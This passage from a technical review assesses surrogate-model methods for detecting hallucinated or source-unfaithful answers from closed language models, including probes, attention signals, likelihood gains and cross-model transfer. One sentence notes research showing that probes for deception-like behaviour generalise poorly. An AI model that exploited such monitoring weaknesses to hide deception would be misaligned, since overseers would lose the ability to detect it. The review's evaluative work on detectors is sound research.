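where b is the median distance. It then takes the eigenvalues λ of this table and computes ‖λ‖ₚ / ‖λ‖₂ with p = 0.1. The result is low if the answers form one tight group, with a single dominant eigenvalue, and higher if they scatter.

Dividing by the median removes the overall scale, so ten answers that all differ slightly from one another get almost the same EigenWD as ten that all differ greatly, provided the distances within each set are equal. AvgWD distinguishes the two cases, but the experiments on closed models report only EigenWD.

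Those experiments used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-chat as closed models and three small models as surrogates. SciQ contains science questions, NQ-open general-knowledge questions and Math500 mathematical problems. The table shows the AUROC with ten samples. The method in the last column compares the answers only as text and needs no surrogate.

| Closed model and task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Text similarity |
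|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SciQ | 0.603 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o-mini, NQ-open | 0.641 | 0.630 | 0.661 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Math500 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.680 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek-chat, SciQ | 0.648 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek-chat, NQ-open | 0.786 | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-chat, Math500 | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.747 | 0.834 |

EigenWD averages 0.712 over the 18 combinations and text similarity averages 0.671, so the surrogate helps, though less than the paper's claim to "significantly" outperform all baselines suggests. Text similarity scored higher in three combinations. Two of these were the Math500 tests with Qwen3-8B, where it led by about 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for DeepSeek-chat. Doubling the number of samples to 20 raised EigenWD's average only to 0.723. The newest surrogate was the worst of the three on mathematics, and Llama-2-7B, the oldest,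 was often the best, so a checker cannot simply pick the most capable open model.

The labels in these tests record whether answers matched a reference answer, not whether a source supported them. GPT-4o-mini labelled the Math500 answers, including its own. The closest test of source faithfulness was a news summarisation task judged by GPT-4o. Ding and colleagues ran it only on open models with access to their internals, and the two scores ranged from 0.625 to 0.694.

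The method shares the main weakness of repeated sampling. If the museum's assistant returns "4.30 pm" ten times, every distance is zero and AvgWD indicates perfect agreement, whether or not the time is correct. The score also applies to the question as a whole rather than to each answer. As with the confidence that Shrivastava and colleagues borrowed from Llama 2, the service can use it to identify risky questions, but not to pick the wrong answer out of ten.

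*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses a surrogate's attention to clean up a reasoning trace before an existing detector scores it, because parts of a long trace can mislead the detector. The method measures how much the final answer attends to each reasoning step, combines this with a vector that represents the step, and uses the result to select which steps to keep. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B supplied the attention and the vectors for two smaller models whose internals the researchers treated as hidden. Detection improved for both models on all four benchmarks. The largest gains the paper highlights were 5.92% and 8.04%, most of the improvement achieved with the models' own internals.

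That is a favourable case for a surrogate, because Qwen3-32B was several times larger than either model and came from the same family as one of them. The method also needs the full text of the reasoning, which providers of closed models often withhold.

### A linear probe at the last full stop

With task labels, a checker can train a probe to find the useful pattern in the hidden states. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used one of the simplest designs. They joined a source and a continuation, ran a surrogate over the text, and recorded only the residual stream vector at the last token, normally a full stop. A linear probe then used this vector to estimate the probability that the last sentence was unfaithful.

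The position makes sense because information flows only forwards. At the "30" in "Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.30 pm.", the surrogate has not yet processed the end of the sentence, but by the full stop it has processed the notice and the whole answer.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the test sentences for the two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. It was given an article and its summary, and had to replace one sentence of the summary. An unfaithful replacement had to be grammatical, run to at most 40 words, and include a made-up factual detail that was not in the article. A faithful one had the same length limit and could use only information from the article. Because one model wrote both kinds, the probe could not succeed merely by recognising the author. It could still pick up on side effects of the two instructions, such as more striking details in the invented sentences.

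The third collection, ContraTales, is harder. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, completed short stories whose first sentence sets a constraint. In one story, a man has been bald for ten years. After several sentences about his day, he goes to the barber either for scalp oil, which fits the story, or for a haircut, which contradicts it. Both endings use ordinary words and introduce no suspicious names.

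The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful sentences that the detector flags). If half the sentences are unfaithful, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.67. The probe reached 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.97 on XSum. On ContraTales it reached 0.84 with Gemma-2-27B as the surrogate. For the smaller Gemma-2-9B, the paper gives 0.70 in one place and 0.75 in another, neither far above the score for flagging everything.

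O'Neill and colleagues report that a probe trained on one news collection also worked on the other with little loss, though they plot the scores without giving the numbers. A detector based on shared words fell from 0.78 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.42 on XSum. The probe's result is good evidence that it does not depend on the style of one news outlet, but much weaker evidence that it would work on a closed model's real errors, because the same model wrote the unfaithful sentences in both collections from the same instructions.

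O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial errors may make the detector look better than it is. A small experiment in LLM-Check adds to the concern. Sriramanan and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on Llama-2-7B's hidden states, using human-labelled passages from FAVA, and reached AUROCs of only 0.558 and 0.565 at the two layers they tried, which is close to chance. The comparison is rough because they had only about 230 training passages, an older surrogate and no source text. Still, the gap between these scores and 0.99 is too large to assume that the news results carry over.

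What the probe learned is also less clear than the paper's title implies. O'Neill and colleagues applied it to a million stretches of ordinary text. The highest-scoring passages showed no consistent pattern, but the lowest-scoring ones, which should be the most faithful, repeated themselves, often word for word. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B while it wrote summaries. Pushing the states strongly towards "unfaithful" gave a hallucination rate of 86% and almost no repetition, while pushing them strongly the other way cut the hallucination rate to 35% but made 84% of the summaries repetitive.

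The direction may thus partly measure whether text repeats what came before. Repetition is a sensible clue, since a summary that copies its source is seldom unfaithful, but using it could penalize a correct answer that is worded unusually.

Training the surrogate for two more rounds on 1,000 correct story endings raised the probe's F1 on ContraTales from 0.75 to 0.89 with Gemma-2-9B. This extra training needed no unfaithful examples, although training the probe still did.

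### Eighteen signals and a trained classifier

Singh and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave a classifier almost everything they could measure. Their eighteen signals produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, because some have a separate value for every layer or attention head. The counts below are for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers with 28 heads each.

| Signals | What they measure | Numbers |
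|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the residual stream at each layer | 28 |
| 2 | Attention from the answer to the source, for each head | 784 |
| 3 | How widely each head spreads its attention | 784 |
| 4 | Size of the MLP's output at each layer | 28 |
| 5–7, 11–18 | Perplexity, early predictions, and averages, slopes and combinations of other signals | about 20 |
| 8 | Score from HHEM-2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 1 |
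| 9–10 | Length of the answer relative to the source, and the overlap in words | 2 |

Averaging over all the tokens in an answer can hide differences between them, so signals 16 to 18 are computed from each token's share of attention to the source, averaged over all heads. Signal 16 is the lowest share of any token, so one unsupported token can stand out in a long answer. Signal 17 is the variance of the shares, and signal 18 shows whether attention to the source fades towards the end of the answer.

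Four standard classifiers process all these numbers, and a fifth combines their outputs. On RAGTruth, the version trained on RAGTruth alone was always at least as good as the general version. The table gives the best results for each surrogate. Its third column gives the attention measurements (signals 2 and 3) as a share of the classifier's inputs. The last column gives the number of signals that pointed the opposite way on LLM-AggreFact, the collection that Singh and colleagues kept out of training.

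| Surrogate | Best AUROC on RAGTruth | Share of inputs from attention | Signals reversed on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.825 | 90% | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 92% | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 85% | 8 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.824 | 95% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 95% | 9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.819 | 96% | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 93% | 6 |

These scores are far better than the untrained scores on RAGTruth, and even the smallest surrogate scores within 0.012 of the best. The LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters beat the one with 8 billion, a result Singh and colleagues emphasize, but a gap of 0.005 on roughly 2,260 test answers is weak evidence for any rule about size.

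The data split may have helped the classifier. RAGTruth contains answers by different models to the same prompts, and the paper describes a stratified split but does not mention whether it kept the answers about each document together. If it did not, the classifier may have been trained on five answers about a document and then tested on the sixth. It would not have this advantage when a museum service used it on a new notice.

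The paper also reports separate AUROCs for the six generators, between 0.814 and 0.849 with the two best surrogates, but these come from artificial groups. Singh and colleagues state in the section on limitations that the processed data did not record which model had written which answer, so they formed six groups of 377 answers each. The 0.849 given earlier for GPT-4 is therefore not a result on GPT-4's answers. The differences between the groups show only how much AUROC varies between groups of this size, so they do not support the paper's conclusion that the detector does not depend on which model wrote the answer.

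Singh and colleagues compared their surrogates with ReDeEP, a method that examines the generator's own internals and scores 0.733 or 0.746 on RAGTruth, depending on the version. All seven surrogates scored higher. This does not mean that another model's internals are more informative than the generator's, because ReDeEP reduces the internals to two scores and does not use HHEM. Xiong and colleagues have a stronger method of the same kind, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. They report an AUC above 0.80 on RAGTruth with both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

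### Why source attention dominates

The two attention signals together account for more than 88% of what the random forest, one of the four classifiers, relied on, and attention to the source alone accounts for about half. A plausible reason is that when a detail in the answer comes from the source, some attention heads can find the matching passage and give it weight. An invented detail has no matching passage, so attention goes elsewhere.

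But attention accounts for most of the 88% because it supplies 85% to 96% of the classifier's inputs. If every input were equally useful, attention would still receive about that share of the importance. The figure does not show that an attention measurement is more useful than a measurement of anything else.

A second result that seems to favour attention has a similar flaw. Singh and colleagues used RAGTruth labels to give more weight to the heads that best separated faithful from unfaithful answers. The weighted sum beat the plain average of attention to the source by 0.43 to 0.52 in AUROC. The full classifier reached only 0.837, so the plain average must have scored about 0.4 or lower, unless the weighted sum outperformed the classifier. A score below 0.5 is expected if the average was used to predict unfaithfulness, because faithful answers should draw more on the source. Reversing the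 average's sign would bring its score above 0.5, and much of the weighted sum's gain may come from this reversal.

Attention should also be better at exposing inventions than contradictions. The "4.30" in the museum's fluent answer is wrong, but the surrogate may still attend strongly to its obvious counterpart in the notice, "4.15". Results on the contradictory stories in ContraTales offer some support. Lookback Lens, a detector that compares attention to the source with attention to the new text, trailed the probe of O'Neill and colleagues by only 5 to 8 points on news, but scored 0.48 on the stories, against the probe's 0.75. When O'Neill and colleagues traced the probe's score back through the surrogate, they found a steady contribution from a few MLP layers and none from attention heads. In their separate classifier with 35 features, however, attention to the best-matching part of the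 source became more important on the contradictory stories.

Longer documents also cause difficulty. Singh and colleagues trained on sources cut to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. Of the signals from Pythia-1.4B, those based on attention changed most between the two datasets. A longer source contains more tokens that can attract attention, so it may receive a larger share even when the answer is no better supported. All seven detectors also scored 5 to 8 percentage points below MiniCheck, a checker that judges only the text, in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful answers and the accuracy on unfaithful ones.

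Singh and colleagues list six signals that stayed stable on the new data and describe all six as measures of the model's internal state. One of them, the HHEM score, comes from a different model. The HHEM score, the length ratio and the word overlap are also nearly the same whichever surrogate the checker uses. That could be one reason seven such different surrogates score within 0.023 of each other. A run without these three signals would show how much the surrogate's internals contribute, but the paper does not report one.

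## Why an answer the surrogate finds improbable can still be checked

A surrogate check always involves text that the surrogate did not write, and sometimes text that it would hardly ever write. The museum's odd answer, "Past quarter after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new", is an extreme case. One objection is that the surrogate's activity on such a sentence may have little to do with the notice. Training shaped the surrogate's hidden states to predict ordinary text, so on a very unusual sentence they may mostly reflect the strange wording, and a probe trained on normal sentences may give a meaningless score.

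Part of this objection rests on a misleading standard, because a surrogate is very unlikely to write any particular long sentence. For example, if the fluent answer "Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.30 pm" has 15 tokens with a mean log-probability of −1.4, its total log-probability is −21, and the surrogate would produce exactly those words about once in 1.3 billion attempts. It would produce an odd answer of the same length with a mean of −3.2 about once in 7 × 10²⁰ attempts. If a surrogate could only be used to check answers it was likely to write, it could not be used to check the fluent answer either. Odd wording is a problem if it hides the difference between supported and unsupported answers, rather than merely making both less probable.

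### What judging requires

Judging an answer requires less of the surrogate than writing it. To write the odd answer, the surrogate would have to choose words over others that it finds much more likely. The checker only needs the surrogate's internal activity to differ measurably depending on whether the notice supports the answer. Similarly, most people would never describe an admission time this way, but they could still compare the description with the notice.

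Improbability also matters less when faithful and unfaithful answers share it. Take a second odd sentence, "Past half after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new", which is false. Let h_f and h_u be the hidden states for ordinary versions of the faithful and the unfaithful answer, and suppose that the odd wording shifts both by the same vector d. For a linear probe with weights w, the difference between the scores of the two odd answers is

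w · (h_u + d) − w · (h_f + d) = w · (h_u − h_f)

The shift cancels, so the probe ranks the odd pair exactly as it would rank the ordinary pair. In real transformers, the effect of the wording can depend on the content, so the shift may not cancel exactly.

Even in this ideal case, the shift cancels only when the two answers are equally odd. The museum service also has to compare the odd faithful answer with the fluent unfaithful one. The difference is then w · (h_u − h_f) − w · d, so a probe that responds strongly to odd wording will flag the faithful answer instead. The checker therefore needs a probe for which w · d is close to zero. It helps to train the probe on faithful and unfaithful answers that are equally odd, because oddness then doesn't predict the label.

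The surrogate also has the source in its context. When it processes "quarter after four", attention can bring in "4.15" from the notice. The surrogate need not have learned this museum's last admission time, but it must be able to relate two ways of giving a time. A weak model may fail at that, whatever probability it gives the sentence.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that a model's hidden states reflect whether a source supports a text, even when the model did not write that text. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which the prompt contains the source: summarising news, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. For the last two tasks, they created unfaithful examples by keeping a reference response from the dataset and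 changing its source. For example, one response places a pub called Clowns near The Sorrento. They removed the attribute identifying Clowns as a pub, so the source no longer fully supports the response.

Because the response stays the same when the source is altered, a probe cannot use the response's wording alone to identify which version of the source came with it. The probe has to use the relation between the response and the source, or signs that someone altered the source. For example, one altered source describes Elvis Presley as one of the least well-known musicians of the 20th century, and a probe might detect the absurdity of that statement without comparing it with the response.

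The probes detected hallucinations reliably on data similar to their training data, and on two of the three tasks the best probe reached an F1 above 90% for whole responses. They transferred poorly between tasks and from edited examples to errors that a model had made on its own. CH-Wang and colleagues say edited examples are less useful because they differ from the errors the probe later has to find. A museum service that built its training set by altering notices could have the same problem.

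### Comparing an answer with and without its source

A checker can use the same idea of cancellation with probabilities. The surrogate processes the answer twice, once with the notice and once without it, and the checker subtracts the mean log-probabilities:

G = (1/T) · Σₜ [ log P(yₜ | q, C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

G is the gain from the source. A positive value means that the notice made the answer more probable. With invented numbers, the museum's two answers might come out like this:

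| Answer | Mean log-probability with notice | Without notice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (faithful) | −3.2 | −5.0 | +1.8 |
| Fluent (unfaithful) | −1.4 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The fluent answer has a much higher raw score, but the odd one has a higher gain. Without the notice, nothing in the surrogate's input points to a quarter past four, and it rates "4.30" as quite plausible. Adding the notice makes a quarter past four more probable and "4.30" less probable.

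To see why the wording matters less here, split the probability of an answer y into the probability of its meaning m and the probability of these particular words for that meaning:

log P(y | q, C) = log P(m | q, C) + log P(y | m, q, C)

If the notice does not affect how the surrogate would phrase a given meaning, the last term is the same in both runs and cancels. The total gain is then log P(m | q, C) − log P(m | q), which is how much the notice raises the log probability of the claim itself. In information theory, the total gain is called the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the source.

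In practice, the notice does affect which phrasing the surrogate finds likely. It contains "4.15 pm", which makes those digits more probable and "quarter after four" a less likely way to give the same time. An answer that copies the notice's words therefore gains more probability than an equally faithful paraphrase.

Copying can also hide an error. Suppose an answer has 12 tokens, and the notice raises the log-probability of eleven of them by 0.5 each because they repeat its wording. The twelfth is a false "30". Its log-probability falls by 4, making it about 55 times less probable, but the mean gain is positive, at (11 × 0.5 − 4) / 12 = +0.125. The fluent answer had a negative gain only because the invented figures made its ordinary words easy to predict even without the notice. Looking for the largest fall at any single token would expose the "30", although it might also flag an unusual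 phrase in a correct answer.

A gain near zero is ambiguous too. "Enjoy your visit" gains almost nothing from the notice but is harmless, and a correct admission time may gain little if the surrogate learned it during training. The checker would need labelled answers to find out how often such cases occur.

Some published scores also subtract a baseline, though a different one. Creo and colleagues compared how probable the same word was under several models. Fast-DetectGPT, a method for telling machine-written text from human writing, draws alternative tokens for each position and compares their log-probabilities with those of the actual text. *DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes and builds on it. If a sentence names an obscure town, most alternatives will be improbable too, so the comparison corrects for positions where the token is hard to predict. It does not correct for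 odd wording, because the alternatives to "Past quarter after four" would be ordinary words with much higher probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT's results therefore cannot replace a test of G.

### When another model wrote the text

If a surrogate's internal activity were useful only on text it might have written itself, a detector should do much worse when another model wrote the text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, using five open models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to factual questions. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date, citation or similar detail as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels.

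They trained two kinds of detector. One was a linear probe on the hidden states of an unchanged model. The other also used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's layers without changing the original weights. The table gives the AUROC for Llama models on their own text, where likelihood should be most useful.

| Model and type of answer | Perplexity | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
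|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long answers | 0.706 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short trivia answers | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short trivia answers | 0.812 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

On long answers, the hidden states clearly contain information about errors that perplexity misses.

Each of the five models had a LoRA detector trained on its own answers, and that detector then scored the other models' answers. Its AUROC on those was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. In a separate test, a detector on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether its training text came from that model or from Llama-3.1-8B, with differences of at most 0.02.

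This is good evidence that a surrogate does not have to have written the answer it checks. It is weaker evidence about improbable text, because all five chat models answered the same kind of factual prompt and probably wrote in similar ways. Obeso and colleagues did not report the probability each detector's model assigned to the others' answers. The cross-model test also used LoRA throughout, so it does not show whether a linear probe on an unchanged surrogate would transfer as well.

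Detectors based on larger models consistently scored higher, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller one does not know and so cannot distinguish from inventions. They also note that the larger models had more trainable LoRA parameters, which may explain part of their advantage as detectors. The smaller model's handicap should be less when the surrogate has a source, such as the museum notice, that supplies the fact. The study did not target contradictions of a source, so its results cannot show how much less.

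*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) found a clearer advantage for a model's own text. Its method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, leaves the model unchanged, and fits a linear probe to the resulting hidden states. The paper tested transfer across three sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and across model families with Gemma 3 12B, using only the short factual questions of TriviaQA.

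Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model, which suggests that some of the useful signal is specific to the model that wrote the answer. Small detectors transferred worse to stronger generators. For a given generator, however, the best detector was usually the one based on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, even when another model had written the answers. On this evidence, a large unrelated model would be a better surrogate for a closed model than a small related one.

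A detector can transfer well on such questions without evaluating the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh also trained a version that ran before the model had written anything. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it beat an ordinary linear probe that ran on the finished answer. This version sees only the question, and questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, as Shrivastava and colleagues found with GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some of the transfer on TriviaQA may therefore come from recognizing hard questions. This is less likely to explain the results of Obeso and colleagues, because a long answer to one prompt often mixes true and invented details.

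Changing the task hurt detection far more than changing the generator did. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, their method's AUROC was 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on medical questions and 0.516 on mathematics. Gemma 3 12B was both generator and detector in all of these tests, so the scores can't be explained by text from another model. For a museum service that borrows a detector from another field, the change of task is a greater concern than the closed model's style.

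Both studies measured factuality. Singh and colleagues report results by generator, but these cannot provide the missing evidence on source faithfulness because their groups of answers were artificial.

Training a probe on text that the model did not write raises a related concern. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (ACL 2026) compares such "off-policy" text with text that the model wrote under various conditions. It reports that probes generalise robustly for behaviours that are evident in the text, but are highly vulnerable to changes in the data for behaviours that involve intent, such as deception. Source faithfulness appears closer to the first group, and reasoning faithfulness to the second.

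### Training the surrogate to imitate the generator

Some researchers respond to the objection by training the surrogate on text collected from the closed model, so that it writes in the same way. The surrogate then assigns higher probability to the closed model's style, and its uncertainty should become more like the closed model's.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) call their version DisAAD in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. For each of 100 prompts, they kept the ten responses from the closed model that agreed most closely in meaning. They then used LoRA to train a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on these 1,000 examples. The training rewarded this surrogate for giving a high probability to the closed model's tokens and for writing responses that a second network, the discriminator, classified as the closed model's. They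 trained the discriminator at the same time to distinguish the surrogate's responses from the closed model's.

To score an answer, the trained surrogate processes it by teacher forcing. DisAAD uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities discard the overall level of the logits. DisAAD treats that level as evidence. It takes the K highest logits at each position, sets any negative ones to zero, and computes

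EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

where αₖ is the k-th of these values. EU is high when even the best candidates have low logits. A second quantity, AU, is high when the evidence is spread evenly over several candidates. DisAAD multiplies the two and averages the product over the answer's most uncertain tokens.

Neither quantity depends on which token the closed model chose at that position, so DisAAD, like Gorbett and Jana's entropy score, handles odd wording well but a false "30" poorly.

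Cui and colleagues compared the trained surrogate with the same model before training. The results are AUROCs for factuality on TruthfulQA.

| Generator | Untrained surrogate | After imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 |

Training helped each time, but the untrained surrogate already provided about nine-tenths of the improvement over guessing. On GPT-4's answers, training added 0.030, about as much as the uncertainty of 0.028 the paper reports for the trained result. The best method based on repeated sampling reached 0.661 there, so an untrained surrogate with this score already had most of DisAAD's lead over sampling.

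Changing the surrogate's size affected its score about as much as training it did. On Llama-2-70B's answers, the trained surrogate scored 0.777 with 1 billion parameters, 0.802 with 3 billion and 0.780 with 8 billion. The trained 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the untrained 3-billion-parameter one. Cui and colleagues suggest that larger models are overconfident. That would conflict with the two probe studies, where larger models did better, but the studies use different kinds of scores, and one set of answers is weak evidence.

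The strongest results for imitation come from a different task, distinguishing machine-written passages from human ones. Zeng and colleagues used Fast-DetectGPT for this, with a surrogate in place of the closed model. They trained the surrogate, Llama-2-7B, on 5,000 examples of closed models' text. The table gives the AUROC, with one column for a surrogate trained only on GPT-4's text.

| Machine-written text | Untrained | Trained on the same model's text | Trained only on GPT-4's text |
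|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, biomedical | 0.905 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Claude 3, biomedical | 0.888 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Claude 3, news | 0.914 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Claude 3, stories | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Training the surrogate to imitate a closed model clearly improved detection here, but the choice of model hardly mattered. GPT-4's text was nearly as useful as Claude 3's own text for training a surrogate to detect Claude 3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that closed models write in similar ways. The surrogate may have learned their general style, which is enough for detection.

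The benefit also depended on the surrogate. GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older model, gained at most 0.010 on Claude 3's text. On news it scored 0.983 without any training, slightly above the 0.977 that the same comparison gives for the trained Llama 2. (The paper reports different values for what appears to be the same trained Llama 2 in different experiments, so small gaps mean little.)

Zeng and colleagues support their approach with a theorem. It assumes that human and machine text differ by at least Δ in Fast-DetectGPT's score when the closed model itself computes it. With enough training examples, the surrogate's score for a passage will, with high probability, be within Δ/3 of the closed model's, so even if both groups' scores move toward each other by that amount, a gap of at least Δ/3 remains. Close imitation is therefore sufficient to separate the two groups, but it isn't necessary, since a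 surrogate whose scores are all shifted by the same large constant would separate them just as well.

A surrogate that imitates the closed model also learns its habitual mistakes, which is a problem for checking faithfulness but not for detecting machine text. DisAAD keeps the responses that agree with one another, so a mistake the closed model repeats every time will pass the filter. If the museum's assistant always gave the closing time as the last admission time, the trained surrogate would learn to give "5 pm" a high probability. The gains on TruthfulQA suggest that this effect did not outweigh the benefits there. Training only on answers known to be faithful would avoid the problem, much as O'Neill and colleagues improved their probe by first training the surrogate on correct story endings.

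### Changing the likelihood on purpose

The most direct test of the objection would change a text's probability without changing its label, and machine-text detection provides such a test. In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six recent models rewrite 16,000 human texts under instructions meant to defeat detectors. One group of instructions called for synonym swaps that distort the text's token probabilities. Their detector, NeuroStat, runs Qwen2-0.5B over a text and gives both the sequence of token log-probabilities and the hidden states to a trained classifier. They trained it on 500 pairs of texts that included none of these attacks.

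The table gives the AUROC. All four rows use Qwen2-0.5B, although its weights stayed fixed only for mean likelihood.

| Signal | All rewrites | Synonym swaps | Altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean likelihood | 0.461 | 0.306 | 0.341 |
| Trained on token log-probabilities | 0.746 | 0.760 | 0.655 |
| Trained on hidden states | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| NeuroStat, using both | 0.834 | 0.805 | 0.712 |

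The synonym swaps made mean likelihood misleading. Reversing its sign would give 0.694, but a checker would need to know in advance which texts to reverse. NeuroStat scored only 0.029 below its overall result. The log-probabilities were still useful when a classifier used them individually, so averaging had discarded much of the information.

With Qwen2-0.5B as the surrogate, NeuroStat's AUROC ranged from 0.796 on text from GPT-5.4 to 0.865 on text from Kimi K2.5. These scores suggest that a surrogate need not reproduce a closed model's output distribution, because Qwen2-0.5B has only half a billion parameters and the models that generated the text are much larger. Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the modest gap between the four closed generators and the two open ones, but that gap is weaker evidence because the surrogate was a different model from all six.

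These results weaken the general claim that improbable text makes a surrogate's signals useless. They do not show that the signals can be used to check faithfulness, because the label here is who wrote the text, and authorship shows in the wording itself. Training the detector also changed all of Qwen2-0.5B's weights, whereas most surrogate checks leave the surrogate's weights unchanged.

### When low likelihood does hurt

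Odd wording does the most harm when the score is based largely or entirely on likelihood. A change in the closed model's style can then shift every answer's score. If an update makes the museum's assistant chattier, the surrogate may still rank the new answers correctly, but the old threshold will flag too many of them. Zeng and colleagues observed a related problem when they kept GPT-Neo-2.7B as a fixed surrogate for successive versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The surrogate's accuracy varied erratically and mostly fell, with a sharp drop for one version of GPT-3.5.

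A trained probe can mistake unusual wording for unfaithfulness if the two went together in its training data. This could happen if the faithful examples came from professional editors and the unfaithful ones from a clumsy model. The probe would then classify the museum answer as unfaithful only because its wording is odd. Testing on more data from the same two groups would not reveal the problem, because the probe could still be highly accurate there.

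Low likelihood can also mean that the surrogate failed to process the text. The altered characters in the last column of the table include lookalike letters and invisible symbols, which break words into unfamiliar tokens. NeuroStat scored lower on these than on any other kind of attack. When Li and colleagues cleaned up the characters first, the AUROC rose from 0.712 to 0.749. Cleaning the text takes almost no computation, but it cannot help a surrogate understand an unfamiliar dialect or connect "quarter after four" with "4.15".

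Without a source, checking is even harder because the surrogate may assign a true but unfamiliar name as low a probability as an invented one.

A museum service can test its own surrogate by varying wording and faithfulness separately, something neither Obeso nor Mrykhin and their coauthors did. It needs four versions of each answer:

| | Ordinary wording | Odd wording |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.15 pm. | Past quarter after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new. |
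| Unfaithful | Last admission on Saturdays is at 4.30 pm. | Past half after four of a Saturday, the door takes in nobody new. |

If the detector separates the two ordinary answers but not the two odd ones, the surrogate is not capturing the content of the odd answers. If it separates both pairs but still rates the odd faithful answer as more suspicious than the ordinary unfaithful one, the surrogate is capturing the content, but the score mixes it with style. The service could then compare answers with and without the notice, or train the probe on examples in which faithful and unfaithful answers vary equally in wording.

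## Moving a trained detector from one surrogate to another

A museum service with a working detector can face two kinds of change. If the provider replaces the closed model, the same surrogate processes answers from a new model. If the service adopts a newer surrogate, the answers still come from the same closed model, but the classifier receives activations from a different surrogate. Papers call both cross-model transfer, although success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

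Obeso et al. and Mrykhin and Malykh tested their detectors on text written by a different model, and most of the detectors kept working. Each detector still used hidden states from the same model as in training, so these results do not show that a detector can move to a new surrogate.

### The same distinction on different axes

A probe can fail on a new surrogate even if that surrogate separates supported from unsupported answers perfectly. Suppose each surrogate's hidden state has only two numbers. In surrogate A, the first is +1 for an unsupported answer and −1 for a supported one, and the second is +1 for chatty wording and −1 for formal wording. Surrogate B holds the same two numbers in the opposite order. A probe fitted on A has the weights w = (1, 0), so its score is the first number, which in B encodes wording instead of support.

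| Answer | State in A | Score in A | State in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, formal | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Unsupported, chatty | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Supported, formal | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Supported, chatty | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |

The probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on A but 0.5 on B, where it measures chattiness. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and nothing in training makes two models use them in the same way. Many models also have hidden states of different lengths, so a probe trained on one cannot run on the other.

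In the toy case, the old probe works on B's states once their two numbers are swapped. If M is the matrix that swaps them, then w · (M h_B) = w · h_A. A checker who does not know M can estimate it without task labels by running both surrogates on the same texts and fitting a linear regression from B's states to A's.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that a linear classifier built for one model still works on another model's states after they pass through a linear map. However, that map was fitted with task supervision, and a checker who has labels for the task could fit a new probe instead. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) covers 42 pairs of models. Its method also learns which layers correspond, since models differ in depth.

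### Three detectors on three models

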